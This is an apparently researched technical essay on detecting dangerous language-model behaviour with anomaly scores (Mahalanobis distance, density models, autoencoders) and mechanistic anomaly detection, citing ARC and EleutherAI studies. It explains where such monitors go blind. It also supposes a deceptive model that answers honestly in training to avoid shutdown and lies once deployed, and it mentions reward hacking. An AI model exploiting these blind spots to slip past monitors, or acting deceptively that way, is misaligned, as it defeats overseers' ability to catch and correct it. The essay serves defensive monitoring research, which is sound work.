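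A set of helpful prompts has no natural classes, so Bai and colleagues changed the background. They calculated D² with the full covariance, then subtracted D² calculated with the same variances but all correlations set to zero. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 4.4 − 8 = −3.6 for A and 10 − 2 = 8 for B, so B still stands out. C, however, gets 27.8 − 50 = −22.2, which is lower than the score of the trusted mean. The simplified score is sensitive to broken correlations, but an extreme deviation can score as normal if the values keep moving together. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that this score performed poorly compared with the plain distance in preliminary experiments.

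A single Gaussian also assumes that trusted activations form one cluster. Suppose one activation value clusters around −5 in half of the trusted conversations and around 5 in the other half, with variance 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A new activation at 0 scores zero, although no trusted activation is near it, while one at the centre of a cluster scores 25/26. Using a separate mean for each class solves this if the designer has class labels. *AdaptiveGuard* uses one mean for safe examples and one for unsafe examples and takes the smaller distance, so its anomaly score flags only conversations that resemble neither group, and not familiar kinds of harm.

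**Nearest-neighbour** scores keep all the trusted activations and measure how far a new one is from the closest few, so the clusters can have any shape. They assume that a given distance is equally unusual everywhere. If activations are about 0.1 apart in one cluster and about 1 apart in another, a new activation 0.8 from the tight cluster is well outside it, but a threshold loose enough for the other cluster won't flag it. The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. The new activation would score roughly 8, while a typical member of either cluster scores near 1. Both methods usually use Euclidean distance, so a few activation values with large variances can dominate the score.

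**Normalising flows** can describe much more complicated shapes. A flow is a trained function f that converts activations into points with a simple known distribution, called the prior, and can be run backwards to recover the activations exactly. The density of an activation is

density of x = prior density of f(x) × |det ∂f/∂x|

The last factor measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Using the density as an anomaly score assumes that the flow has learned the trusted distribution accurately, including in the sparse regions where anomalies lie.

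EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with flows it had trained on a base version of Llama 3.1. It used them to convert activations from a fine-tuned version, then scored the converted activations by their prior density. The results were generally poor, and EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the test prompts had shifted the converted activations away from the prior. The same problem applies to any density model trained on a different model or different text from what it monitors.

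An **autoencoder** is a network that compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, and its anomaly score is the error in the rebuilt activation. The assumption is that the network will rebuild trusted activations well and anomalous ones badly. JailDAM, a jailbreak detector described in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), uses this kind of score with an autoencoder fitted to benign inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the best linear autoencoder that compresses each activation to one number keeps the position along the first diagonal. Its squared error is 2 for B and zero for both A and C. Like the simplified relative distance, this score misses an extreme activation that follows the usual pattern.

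**Sparse autoencoders** also allow a score based on which dictionary features are active. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* counts the features active on a new example that were never active on the trusted set. This count assumes that a dangerous input activates a new feature, so it stays at zero if familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination or at ten times their usual strength. It also depends on the size of the trusted set, because many harmless features never appear in a small one. A Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as uncorrelated would respond to the unusual strength but not to the unusual combination. In EleutherAI's tests, both scores performed about as well as the plain distance on raw activations.

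### Why low density does not always mean odd

Most of these scores treat an activation as anomalous when few trusted activations lie near it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) objects that density depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates lowers the density where it spreads points out and raises it where it pushes them together. Yet such a change loses no information, so with unlimited data it shouldn't affect which cases count as anomalies.

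Which value looks more unusual by its density depends on how the value is recorded, even when each version describes the same cases equally well. Suppose a value x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.4 at x = 0.2, so 0.2 looks more unusual. If an engineer records x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and no value looks more unusual than any other. If the engineer records x³, the density is 0.74 where x = 0.9 and 3.33 where x = 0.2, so 0.9 looks more unusual.

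Le Lan and Dinh prove that, by changing only one coordinate, an engineer can give the points almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the original order. Requiring a standard distribution doesn't prevent this, because in two or more dimensions an invertible change can swap the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly Gaussian. A flow could therefore convert every trusted activation perfectly to its prior and still rank anomalies badly.

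In high dimensions, an anomaly score can also miss activations that are unusually close to the mean. If each activation has 5,000 uncorrelated Gaussian values with variance 1, nearly all activations lie about 71 from the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. (The Mahalanobis distances in Feng and colleagues' work typically range from 50 to 100.) An activation exactly at the mean gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although a trusted conversation would practically never produce one. A typicality test addresses this by flagging densities that are too high as well as too low, but Le Lan and Dinh show that its results also depend on the coordinates.

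Some of this worry doesn't apply to the Mahalanobis distance. If an engineer rotates or rescales the activations, or makes any other invertible linear change, and then re-estimates μ and Σ, every D² stays the same. This doesn't hold if the engineer adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, ignores correlations, or makes a nonlinear change. Le Lan and Dinh also built their reorderings deliberately, and they admit that practitioners rarely choose features that obstruct a detector. In one case, EleutherAI found that even a nonlinear change made little difference, since Mahalanobis distances calculated on the output of its flows gave nearly identical results to those on the raw activations.

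But density models have failed even without adversarial inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs themselves. They thought the models were capturing low-level image statistics rather than meaning. Other researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates, but Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that even perfect estimates wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. Lee and colleagues separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 0.94 using only a Gaussian at a classifier's final layer. Their method differed in other ways besides its features, but the comparison suggests a crude density model on suitable features can work better than a sophisticated one on pixels.

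Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is to score the ratio of two densities, one for ordinary cases and one for a background. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The designer has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing where anomalies will appear. A plain density score already depends on such a guess, because it equals a ratio with a background spread evenly over whatever coordinates the designer uses. If the background is the distribution of a named harm, the ratio gives the same ranking as the ideal sufficient-statistic monitor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, but its two Gaussians only approximate the densities, so it lacks full protection against nonlinear changes of coordinates.

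### Choosing the layer and features

The choice of layer therefore affects which differences count as unusual. A layer trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations can make some anomalies easier to see. Feng and colleagues started with a guard model that caught 38.8% of unfamiliar failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score computed from the guard model's last-token activations raised recall to 44.8%. Recall reached only 39.4% with last-token activations from the same model before safety training, and 39.3% with the guard model's activations averaged over all tokens. Podolskiy and colleagues similarly found that unsupported requests stood out clearly in the low-variance directions only after they fine-tuned RoBERTa on supported ones.

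But such training can remove differences that a novelty detector needs. Feng and colleagues suspect that this is why many of their unfamiliar failures produced activations close to ordinary ones, since a model can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training. The problem should be greater in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which looks for reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted, by measuring Mahalanobis distance inside an information bottleneck. This may make anomalies related to the bottleneck's target easier to detect, but information the bottleneck has discarded can't affect the distance.

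The length of an activation can also distort the score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that in image classifiers, length varies in ways that break the Gaussian assumption and make detection worse. It addresses this by normalising the features before fitting the Gaussian. However, rescaling every activation to the same length makes it impossible to detect an anomaly that changes only the length.

No layer is best for every task. The middle layers worked best in Bai and colleagues' large models, while Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers than from the final one. A designer can compare layers by testing them on known anomalies, but the choice then depends on the anomalies in the test. Bai and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 is the best result over all layers and models, and someone without harmful prompts couldn't have known which layer would produce it.

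If a designer has a few harmful examples, it is better to train the detector on them than to use them to choose a layer. When Bai and colleagues gave their detector just ten harmful prompts, the AUROC for the largest model rose to 0.94. Their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as the best result that a model 4,000 times its size achieved without any.

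## How much sensitivity is lost by not naming the target?

A Mahalanobis distance and a probe each reduce an activation from thousands of numbers to one. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) compare any such score to a projection of the data onto a single dimension. Two distributions can differ in many ways that don't show up in that projection. The distance and the probe therefore differ in which changes to the activation affect their scores, and the fair way to compare them is by how many cases of a given danger each catches at the same false-positive rate.

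### The likelihood ratio and the uniform assumption

If an engineer knew how likely every activation was in dangerous conversations and in ordinary ones, the best score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would be the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p_danger(x) / p_normal(x)

An anomaly monitor uses only the denominator of this fraction, p_normal. Flagging activations with a low p_normal gives the same ranking as Λ if p_danger is constant, meaning that dangerous activations are equally likely anywhere in the region where activations can fall. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) credits this argument to Bishop, whose 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* tested a measure of novelty on a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The 2025 paper adds that, under this assumption, a density threshold gives the highest possible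 AUROC.

According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors implicitly assume that unfamiliar values are uniformly distributed. Its numerical example shows how badly this assumption can fail. The figures match ordinary values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The ordinary density is highest at 0, but the unfamiliar density there is ten times as high. At 1, the unfamiliar density is practically zero compared with the ordinary one. A threshold on ordinary density would therefore flag values far from 0, even though the unfamiliar values are concentrated near 0.

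### What the Mahalanobis distance is best at

For Gaussian activations, we can replace the uniform assumption with a more concrete one. Whitening centers, rotates and rescales the activations so that, in ordinary conversations, the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If z is the whitened activation, D² is the sum of its squared coordinates, |z|².

Suppose a danger moves the average activation by a distance s in a direction δ and changes nothing else. Then

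log Λ = s δᵀz − s²/2

As in any case of two Gaussians with the same covariance, the best test is a linear probe, here one pointing along δ.

If the engineer doesn't know δ and treats every direction as equally likely, the right score is Λ averaged over all directions. That average depends only on the length of z and grows with it, so the best test is a threshold on D². The engineer gets the same test by estimating the shift from the activation itself, because the best-fitting shift is z, which gives log Λ = ½D². Under these assumptions, D² is the best available score when a shift may point anywhere, though it may still be a poor one.

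### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose whitened activations have 4,096 coordinates and a danger shifts their mean by s = 5, measured in standard deviations of ordinary activations along the direction of the shift. This is a large change along that direction. But if the shift is spread evenly over the coordinates, each one moves by only 5/64, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

A probe aimed along the shift gives ordinary conversations scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for a 1% FPR is again 2.33. Dangerous conversations average 5 with the same standard deviation, and 99.6% of them score above the threshold.

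D² has a mean of 4,096 in ordinary conversations and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. The threshold for a 1% FPR is about 4,309. For a dangerous conversation the score is

|z + sδ|² = |z|² + 2s δᵀz + s²

The middle term averages zero, so the shift raises the average score by s² = 25, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. D² therefore flags only 2.0% of dangerous conversations, twice its rate for harmless ones.

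A probe at right angles to the shift has 1% recall, no matter how large the shift is. The table gives recall at two false-positive rates for the aimed probe and for D².

| Length of shift | Aimed probe, FPR 1% | D², FPR 1% | Aimed probe, FPR one in a million | D², FPR one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 99.6% | 2.0% | 60% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 55% | over 99.9% | 1% |
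| 21 | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 48% |

At s = 21, D² catches about 99% of cases of a danger that nobody described, while the misaimed probe still catches 1%. The case for anomaly scoring is that it detects large shifts in every direction, but it misses small ones, including shifts that a correctly aimed probe would easily detect.

A stricter threshold widens the gap. A service with a very large number of conversations may need an FPR near one in a million to keep false alarms manageable. At that rate, the aimed probe still detects most shifts of length 5, while D² detects about four in a million.

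D² detects small shifts poorly because it adds up noise from all 4,096 coordinates, while the danger shifts the average in only one direction. A shift of length s adds s² to D² on average, and the noise in D² grows as the square root of the number of coordinates. The shift needed for a given recall therefore grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of coordinates, so sixteen times as many coordinates require a shift about twice as long.

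### How well does a probe have to be aimed?

Few probes point exactly along the shift or exactly at right angles to it. A probe at an angle θ to the shift responds as if the shift had length s cos θ. At 45 degrees, this reduces a shift of 5 to about 3.5, and the probe still catches 89% of cases at a 1% FPR. To match D², the probe only has to be within about 87 degrees of the shift at s = 5, and within about 77 degrees at s = 21.

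A random direction rarely meets these conditions, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all directions are almost at right angles to one another. Only about one in 6,000 is close enough to the shift to match D² at s = 5. A probe for a named harm may therefore do much better than D² on an unforeseen harm that is even slightly related to it, and no better than chance on an unrelated one. How much real harms have in common can't be derived from the model and has to be measured.

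Aiming a probe also takes labelled examples. Suppose the engineer knows the ordinary distribution exactly and points the probe at the average of n dangerous activations, with s = 5. With one example, the probe catches about 3% of new cases at a 1% FPR, barely more than D². It catches 13% with 10 examples, 77% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that ten harmful prompts considerably improved detection for their assistant. When only a few cases of a harm are known, they are still worth using, but they provide little of the advantage of naming a target.

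### How far to trust the model

All these figures assume that ordinary and dangerous activations are exactly Gaussian with the same covariance, and that the engineer knows the ordinary mean and covariance without error. Real activations probably spread more widely. In a Gaussian model of any large dimension, D has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, yet the distances in Feng and colleagues' benchmark typically ran from 50 to 100. Some of that range may come from unfamiliar conversations or from errors in the estimated covariance. But if ordinary conversations account for much of it, a shift of 21 could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

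The assumption of a simple shift, on the other hand, favours the probe. Suppose dangerous activations have the same mean as normal ones but a 5% larger standard deviation in every coordinate. The average D² rises by about 420, and D² catches 98% of cases at a 1% FPR. A linear probe catches 1.3%, whatever its direction. D² is very good at detecting small changes that affect thousands of directions together, but a harmless change of language or format could have the same effect, so this sensitivity could also cause false alarms.

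### Choosing what to preserve again

An engineer can recover some sensitivity by discarding directions before calculating D². The table shows recall for a shift of 5 at a 1% FPR when the whole shift lies within the directions kept.

| Directions kept | Recall of D² |
|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 1 | 99% |

When D² is restricted to one direction, it is a probe that raises an alarm on both sides of the mean, and it does almost as well as the aimed probe. But restricted D² ignores any shift outside the chosen directions, so the engineer has again chosen which information to keep.

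Discarding directions at random lowers recall. Keeping a random 100 of 4,096 directions would retain about 2.4% of the shift's squared length, and recall would fall to roughly 1.1%. For small shifts, keeping m of d directions helps only if they hold more than about √(m/d) of the squared length, which is 16% in this case. The engineer therefore needs a reason to expect danger to show up in the directions kept. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unsupported requests stood out in the low-variance directions, so high variance alone isn't a sufficient reason. Training a model to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones may provide a better one, but it introduces a named target.

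Sensitivity falls slowly as the list of candidate directions grows. Suppose the engineer runs 100 probes and raises an alarm if any of them passes its threshold. Each probe is allowed a hundredth of the total false alarms, so its threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.72. If the shift of 5 lies along one of the 100 directions, the monitor catches about 90% of cases, against 26% for D² calculated over the same directions. With 4,096 candidates, it catches 67%. Even with a million, which is possible because the directions don't have to be at right angles, it catches at least 27%. D² loses sensitivity mainly because it doesn't use a list of candidates. A library like GAVEL's, or a dictionary of learned features, could recover much of that sensitivity if one of its entries points along the unforeseen shift.

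Particle physicists have another way to avoid naming the target. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) compares the density of known background events with the density of all the data collected, including any new signal. Applied to a monitor, this would mean comparing live traffic with the trusted set. If a share ε of live traffic is dangerous and the rest resembles the trusted set, then

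p_live(x) / p_normal(x) = 1 − ε + ε Λ(x)

The ratio of an activation's density in deployment traffic to its density in normal traffic ranks activations in the same order as the ideal likelihood ratio, without anyone having to describe the danger. But when the dangerous fraction of traffic, ε, is one in a million, the ratio is only about 1.001 for an activation a thousand times more likely under danger than under normality. An engineer would have to estimate both densities to within a tenth of a percent to notice the difference. Harmless changes in traffic would also raise the ratio, and they are likely to be much more common than danger.

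### No score detects everything

D² can miss even large differences. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for practically any score computed from one case at a time, there are unfamiliar distributions on which the score does no better than chance. This is true even if the engineer knows the ordinary distribution perfectly. They construct such a distribution by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing how probability is spread among cases with equal scores.

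Their example uses two independent Gaussian coordinates. They draw ordinary points and reverse the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ, so the signs always match. In another version, they move every point onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre. Either change would be obvious in a plot, but every point keeps its original density score, so a density threshold flags exactly as many points as it would in ordinary data. D² and a typicality test fail in the same way.

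A different score would detect these distributions but miss others. The physics paper describes the same limitation in hypothesis testing, where no single test is the most powerful against every alternative in a set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors means little without specifying which unfamiliar data matter.

A better model of ordinary data therefore doesn't always make a better detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs as the true distribution, then trained a second flow on 40,000 samples from it. The second flow modelled those samples noticeably worse than the first, but it was better at detecting photographs of celebrities' faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. Its errors happened to lower the density of the faces more than that of the ordinary samples. The same errors might have made detection worse for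 other unfamiliar images.

### When trusted examples are enough

Some of these problems disappear if dangerous and ordinary activations never overlap. A perfect density model then gives every dangerous activation a density of zero and detects all of them without false alarms. Zhang and colleagues think that image datasets such as photographs and house numbers probably don't overlap. They also use this assumption to answer Le Lan and Dinh, since a change of coordinates can change how values with nonzero density rank but can't make a zero density positive. The assumption is harder to accept for conversations, where harmful flattery and ordinary politeness may produce overlapping activations.

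Even if ordinary and unfamiliar cases never overlap, the model has to be extremely accurate to rank them correctly. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely ordinary cases and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If the model mistakenly moves 1% of the total probability onto the unfamiliar cases, each of them becomes slightly more probable than any ordinary case, which reverses the ranking. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on ordinary data falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83, a change that an engineer could easily overlook. With 100 unfamiliar cases, an error of 0.01% is enough to reverse the ranking.

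In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method can learn to detect unfamiliar data from ordinary examples alone. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they call detection learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the number of examples grows, for every pairing of ordinary and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that no method can do this when every pairing is allowed.

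Overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar distributions is one reason. Fang and colleagues find that when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that for each ordinary distribution, a single detector can come close to the fewest possible false alarms and, on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it, close to the fewest possible misses. Both minimums are zero if the available detectors include one that never raises an alarm and one that always does. The condition then requires a detector with almost no errors of either kind, which is impossible when the distributions overlap.

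This standard is so demanding that even the aimed probe in the worked example fails it, although the probe catches 99.6% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. The theorem rules out a guarantee of near-perfect detection, and a monitor can be useful without that guarantee.

Anomaly detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and anomalous data don't overlap. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection of non-overlapping data is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result to detectors of any form, and to a weaker definition of learnability in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Any set of trusted examples, however large, is consistent with infinitely many ordinary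 distributions, which differ in which other points count as ordinary.

But Garov and Chaudhuri also find assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every unfamiliar point lies more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. Another is that the two kinds of data don't overlap and that either the ordinary or the unfamiliar density changes smoothly. In both cases, if the ordinary data also fit within a region of known size, some fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

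For data with a gap, their method is in effect a nearest-neighbour rule. It accepts a new point if it lies within τ of a trusted example and flags it otherwise. No dangerous point can pass, and false alarms become rarer as the trusted set fills in the space, but this can take a very large number of examples. If ordinary activations are spread evenly through a ball of radius 2τ in d dimensions, each trusted example covers at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume. Covering nearly all of it in 4,096 dimensions would take a number of examples with more than 1,200 digits. If the activations vary in only ten dimensions, the minimum is about a thousand examples, and several thousand might be enough. An engineer can use trusted data to estimate how many dimensions matter, but not to check whether dangerous activations lie more than τ from trusted ones.

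## Does looking at mechanisms improve on measuring distance?

An assistant may praise a business plan because the plan is good or because the user wants praise. If the two replies read the same and their activations are both close to the trusted set, a distance score won't separate them. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to catch such cases by flagging an output when the model produced it by a different internal process from the one it used on the trusted set. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano described his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its outputs don't.

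### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. An operator wants to use the model to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. But the model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays or a robber swaps it for a good fake, so the operator can't tell from the output which will happen.

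The operator collects a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is, then finds an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model keeps predicting a diamond on camera. If the model works by simulating physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. For each new input, the monitor checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. It doesn't for the fake diamond, because the atoms have changed. The picture looks the same only because the robber copied it.

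More generally, let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera. On the trusted set, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new input x*, the monitor asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted set.

This is a different question from whether an activation is unusual. If the vault's emergency lighting comes on, many activations may move far from the trusted average, but the model still predicts a diamond because there is one. With a perfect fake, the activations may stay fairly close to the average even though the reason for the prediction changes.

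But ARC didn't have a working method. It had no adequate definition of an explanation, although it was trying to develop one based on heuristic arguments, which are less strict than proofs. Even with a definition, somebody would have to find the explanations inside a large network, and ARC thought there was a good chance this would be impossible. It remained optimistic partly because, in the examples where its methods failed, other approaches to ELK seemed likely to fail too.

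### Which reasons count as normal?

A model may reach the same prediction for many reasons, and the trusted set may contain a few bad cases that nobody noticed. Suppose the operator knows what share of the trusted cases each reason accounts for, and believes that bad reasons account for at most a share ε in total. Then any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could be the complete set of good ones. ARC assumes the worst, so the monitor accepts a new case only if every such set explains it.

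For example, suppose ε is 1% and three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. The first two together cover more than 99%, so the monitor flags any new case that depends on the third. It doesn't flag cases that depend on either of the others.

This rule can also flag legitimate reasons because they are rare. If a thousand good reasons each account for 0.1% of the trusted cases and ε is 0.1%, each is rare enough that it could be the bad one, so the monitor flags every case that depends on a single reason. ARC considers these false alarms manageable. The operator can lower ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in the trusted set.

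Legitimate reasons that are entirely new are a more serious problem. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the monitor may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a tampered camera. Looking at mechanisms therefore doesn't remove the problem of benign novelty, which can occur in the model's reasons as well as in its activations.

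ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do a great deal that people can't. It also argues that for some purposes, such as catching a deceptive model, it may be enough to flag every new mechanism and have someone check it.

The reply that ARC considers most important is that there may be ways to tell good new reasons from bad ones. One might be to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the robber, the diamond's safety causes both the normal picture and the normal plate reading, just as it does when nobody tries to steal it. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to deceive the camera and the plate separately. The monitor could therefore look for the shared cause of the two readings and accept a new reason if it affects them through that cause. ARC had mostly set this proposal aside until it knew more about what its explanations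 would look like.

Deception raises a further difficulty. A model might give honest answers during training because it expects developers to shut it down otherwise, then give false ones once it is in use. ARC hopes that MAD could tell these situations apart, because the training answers vary with what the model believes about the world, while the later ones vary with its strategy. But a single reason also explains both, which is that the model says whatever serves its goal. Whether the monitor raises an alarm therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides up reasons. Too coarse a division would treat the false answers as normal, while too fine a one would treat a lot of harmless behaviour as new.

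### Models with two ways of answering

To test MAD, researchers need a model that can answer in two ways and a record of which one it used. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models by fine-tuning existing ones on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob says yes whenever the city is east of Greenwich. Alice and Bob both say yes for Tokyo, though for different reasons, but only Bob says yes for Sydney.

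The researchers fitted the detector only to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, because in practice people can check only answers to fairly easy questions. They tested whether it could distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the answer on Alice's easy questions. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into one list and calculated the list's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average.

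The average AUROC was 0.95, or 0.94 in an earlier version of the study. It was almost perfect on arithmetic but only about 0.78 on science questions. The detector combines the two monitor designs by calculating an anomaly score on a summary that preserves a named target, here whether an answer is right. The summary has only one number per layer, which may have made the distance more sensitive.

But a detector could do well on this test without responding to how the model reasons. Every trusted prompt contains the name Alice, so the detector only has to flag prompts where the name is missing. EleutherAI, which ran the study, later replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. None of the test names therefore appeared in the detector's trusted set, but the model had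 learned during fine-tuning which group each name belonged to. The probe-based detector did significantly worse on the new version.

### Results with varied names

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* applied a wide range of detectors to two models fine-tuned with the varied names. The table gives the average and best AUROC among the detectors that score one case at a time.

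| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
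| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Some of the scores were low because there was little to detect. Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere and science questions, and perhaps not on the sentence-implication task either. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but detectors still worked well on Mistral.

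The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment. Llama did learn to answer both by judging the review and by checking it for words from a list of positive words, but the average detector was close to chance. A few detectors did better, but an operator without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which to choose.

The detectors did more than spot wrong answers. With the plain Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions where the correct rule and the faulty rule give the same answer, and 0.79 where they differ. The detector therefore separates identical answers that the model reached in different ways, which at first sight is what MAD is meant to do.

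Another possible explanation is that the model had sorted the names into two groups and the detectors picked this up. Mistral largely failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They can't have been detecting a different way of answering if the model hardly used one. The same sorting could have contributed to the good results on other tasks.

AUROC also does not measure how hard it is to set a threshold. It compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but an operator would have to choose the threshold using the easy, trusted ones. When EleutherAI plotted activations for the population task, Alice's hard questions were well separated from her easy ones. A threshold that flags 1% of the easy questions might therefore flag a large share of the harmless hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult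 to choose a threshold.

### Features closer to the mechanism

Measuring the distance between activations reveals little about how the model used them. EleutherAI therefore tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's final preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part had a different activation. One version used that part's average activation as the replacement. Repeating the estimate for each attention head, a unit that brings in information from other tokens, gives a list of effects showing which heads the answer depended on. A detector can then check whether the list is unusual, using the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor.

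This is closer to ARC's proposal, but it didn't give consistently better results. The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks for detectors that score one case at a time.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
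| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, count of new ones | not reported | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow, density | not reported | 0.58 |

Small differences in this table probably don't mean much, because the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.87 in an earlier EleutherAI update and 0.82 in the later study.

The activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the sparse-autoencoder count. Its correlation with the AUROC of attribution was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did no better than chance. This suggests that attribution picks up something different, but simply combining the two didn't improve detection.

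*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also tried a probe for a named target. The researchers trained it to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that Bob's errors would look like misconceptions. On Mistral it reached 0.84 for the hemisphere questions, but 0.50 for multiplication and 0.41 for addition. A sum with the wrong first digit apparently doesn't resemble a misconception, though a geographical mistake may. The anomaly scores did much better on arithmetic, and they didn't require guessing what kind of error to expect.

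### Single cases and whole batches

The results so far come from what EleutherAI calls the online setting, in which the detector has only the trusted set and must assess each new case as it arrives. An operator needs online detection if even the first dangerous case could do serious harm. In the offline setting, the detector can also use a batch of unlabelled new cases. This is useful when the operator can collect suspicious behaviour over time and correct it later.

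A batch helps because anomalous cases may have something in common. The best offline method, quantum entropy, whitens the activations using the trusted data, then finds the direction in which the new batch varies most. If many of the new cases share an anomaly, that direction probably points towards it. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along this direction.

Quantum entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance applied to single cases. On Llama, performance on the difficult tasks remained poor even with batches, with AUROCs of 0.62 for hemisphere and 0.57 for sentence implication.

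EleutherAI notes that the quirky models may be unusually favourable to this method, because Bob always uses the same faulty rule on a given task. If every anomaly were of a new kind, the method would have no common direction to find. Anomalies were also common in these tests, whereas real dangers are probably rare.

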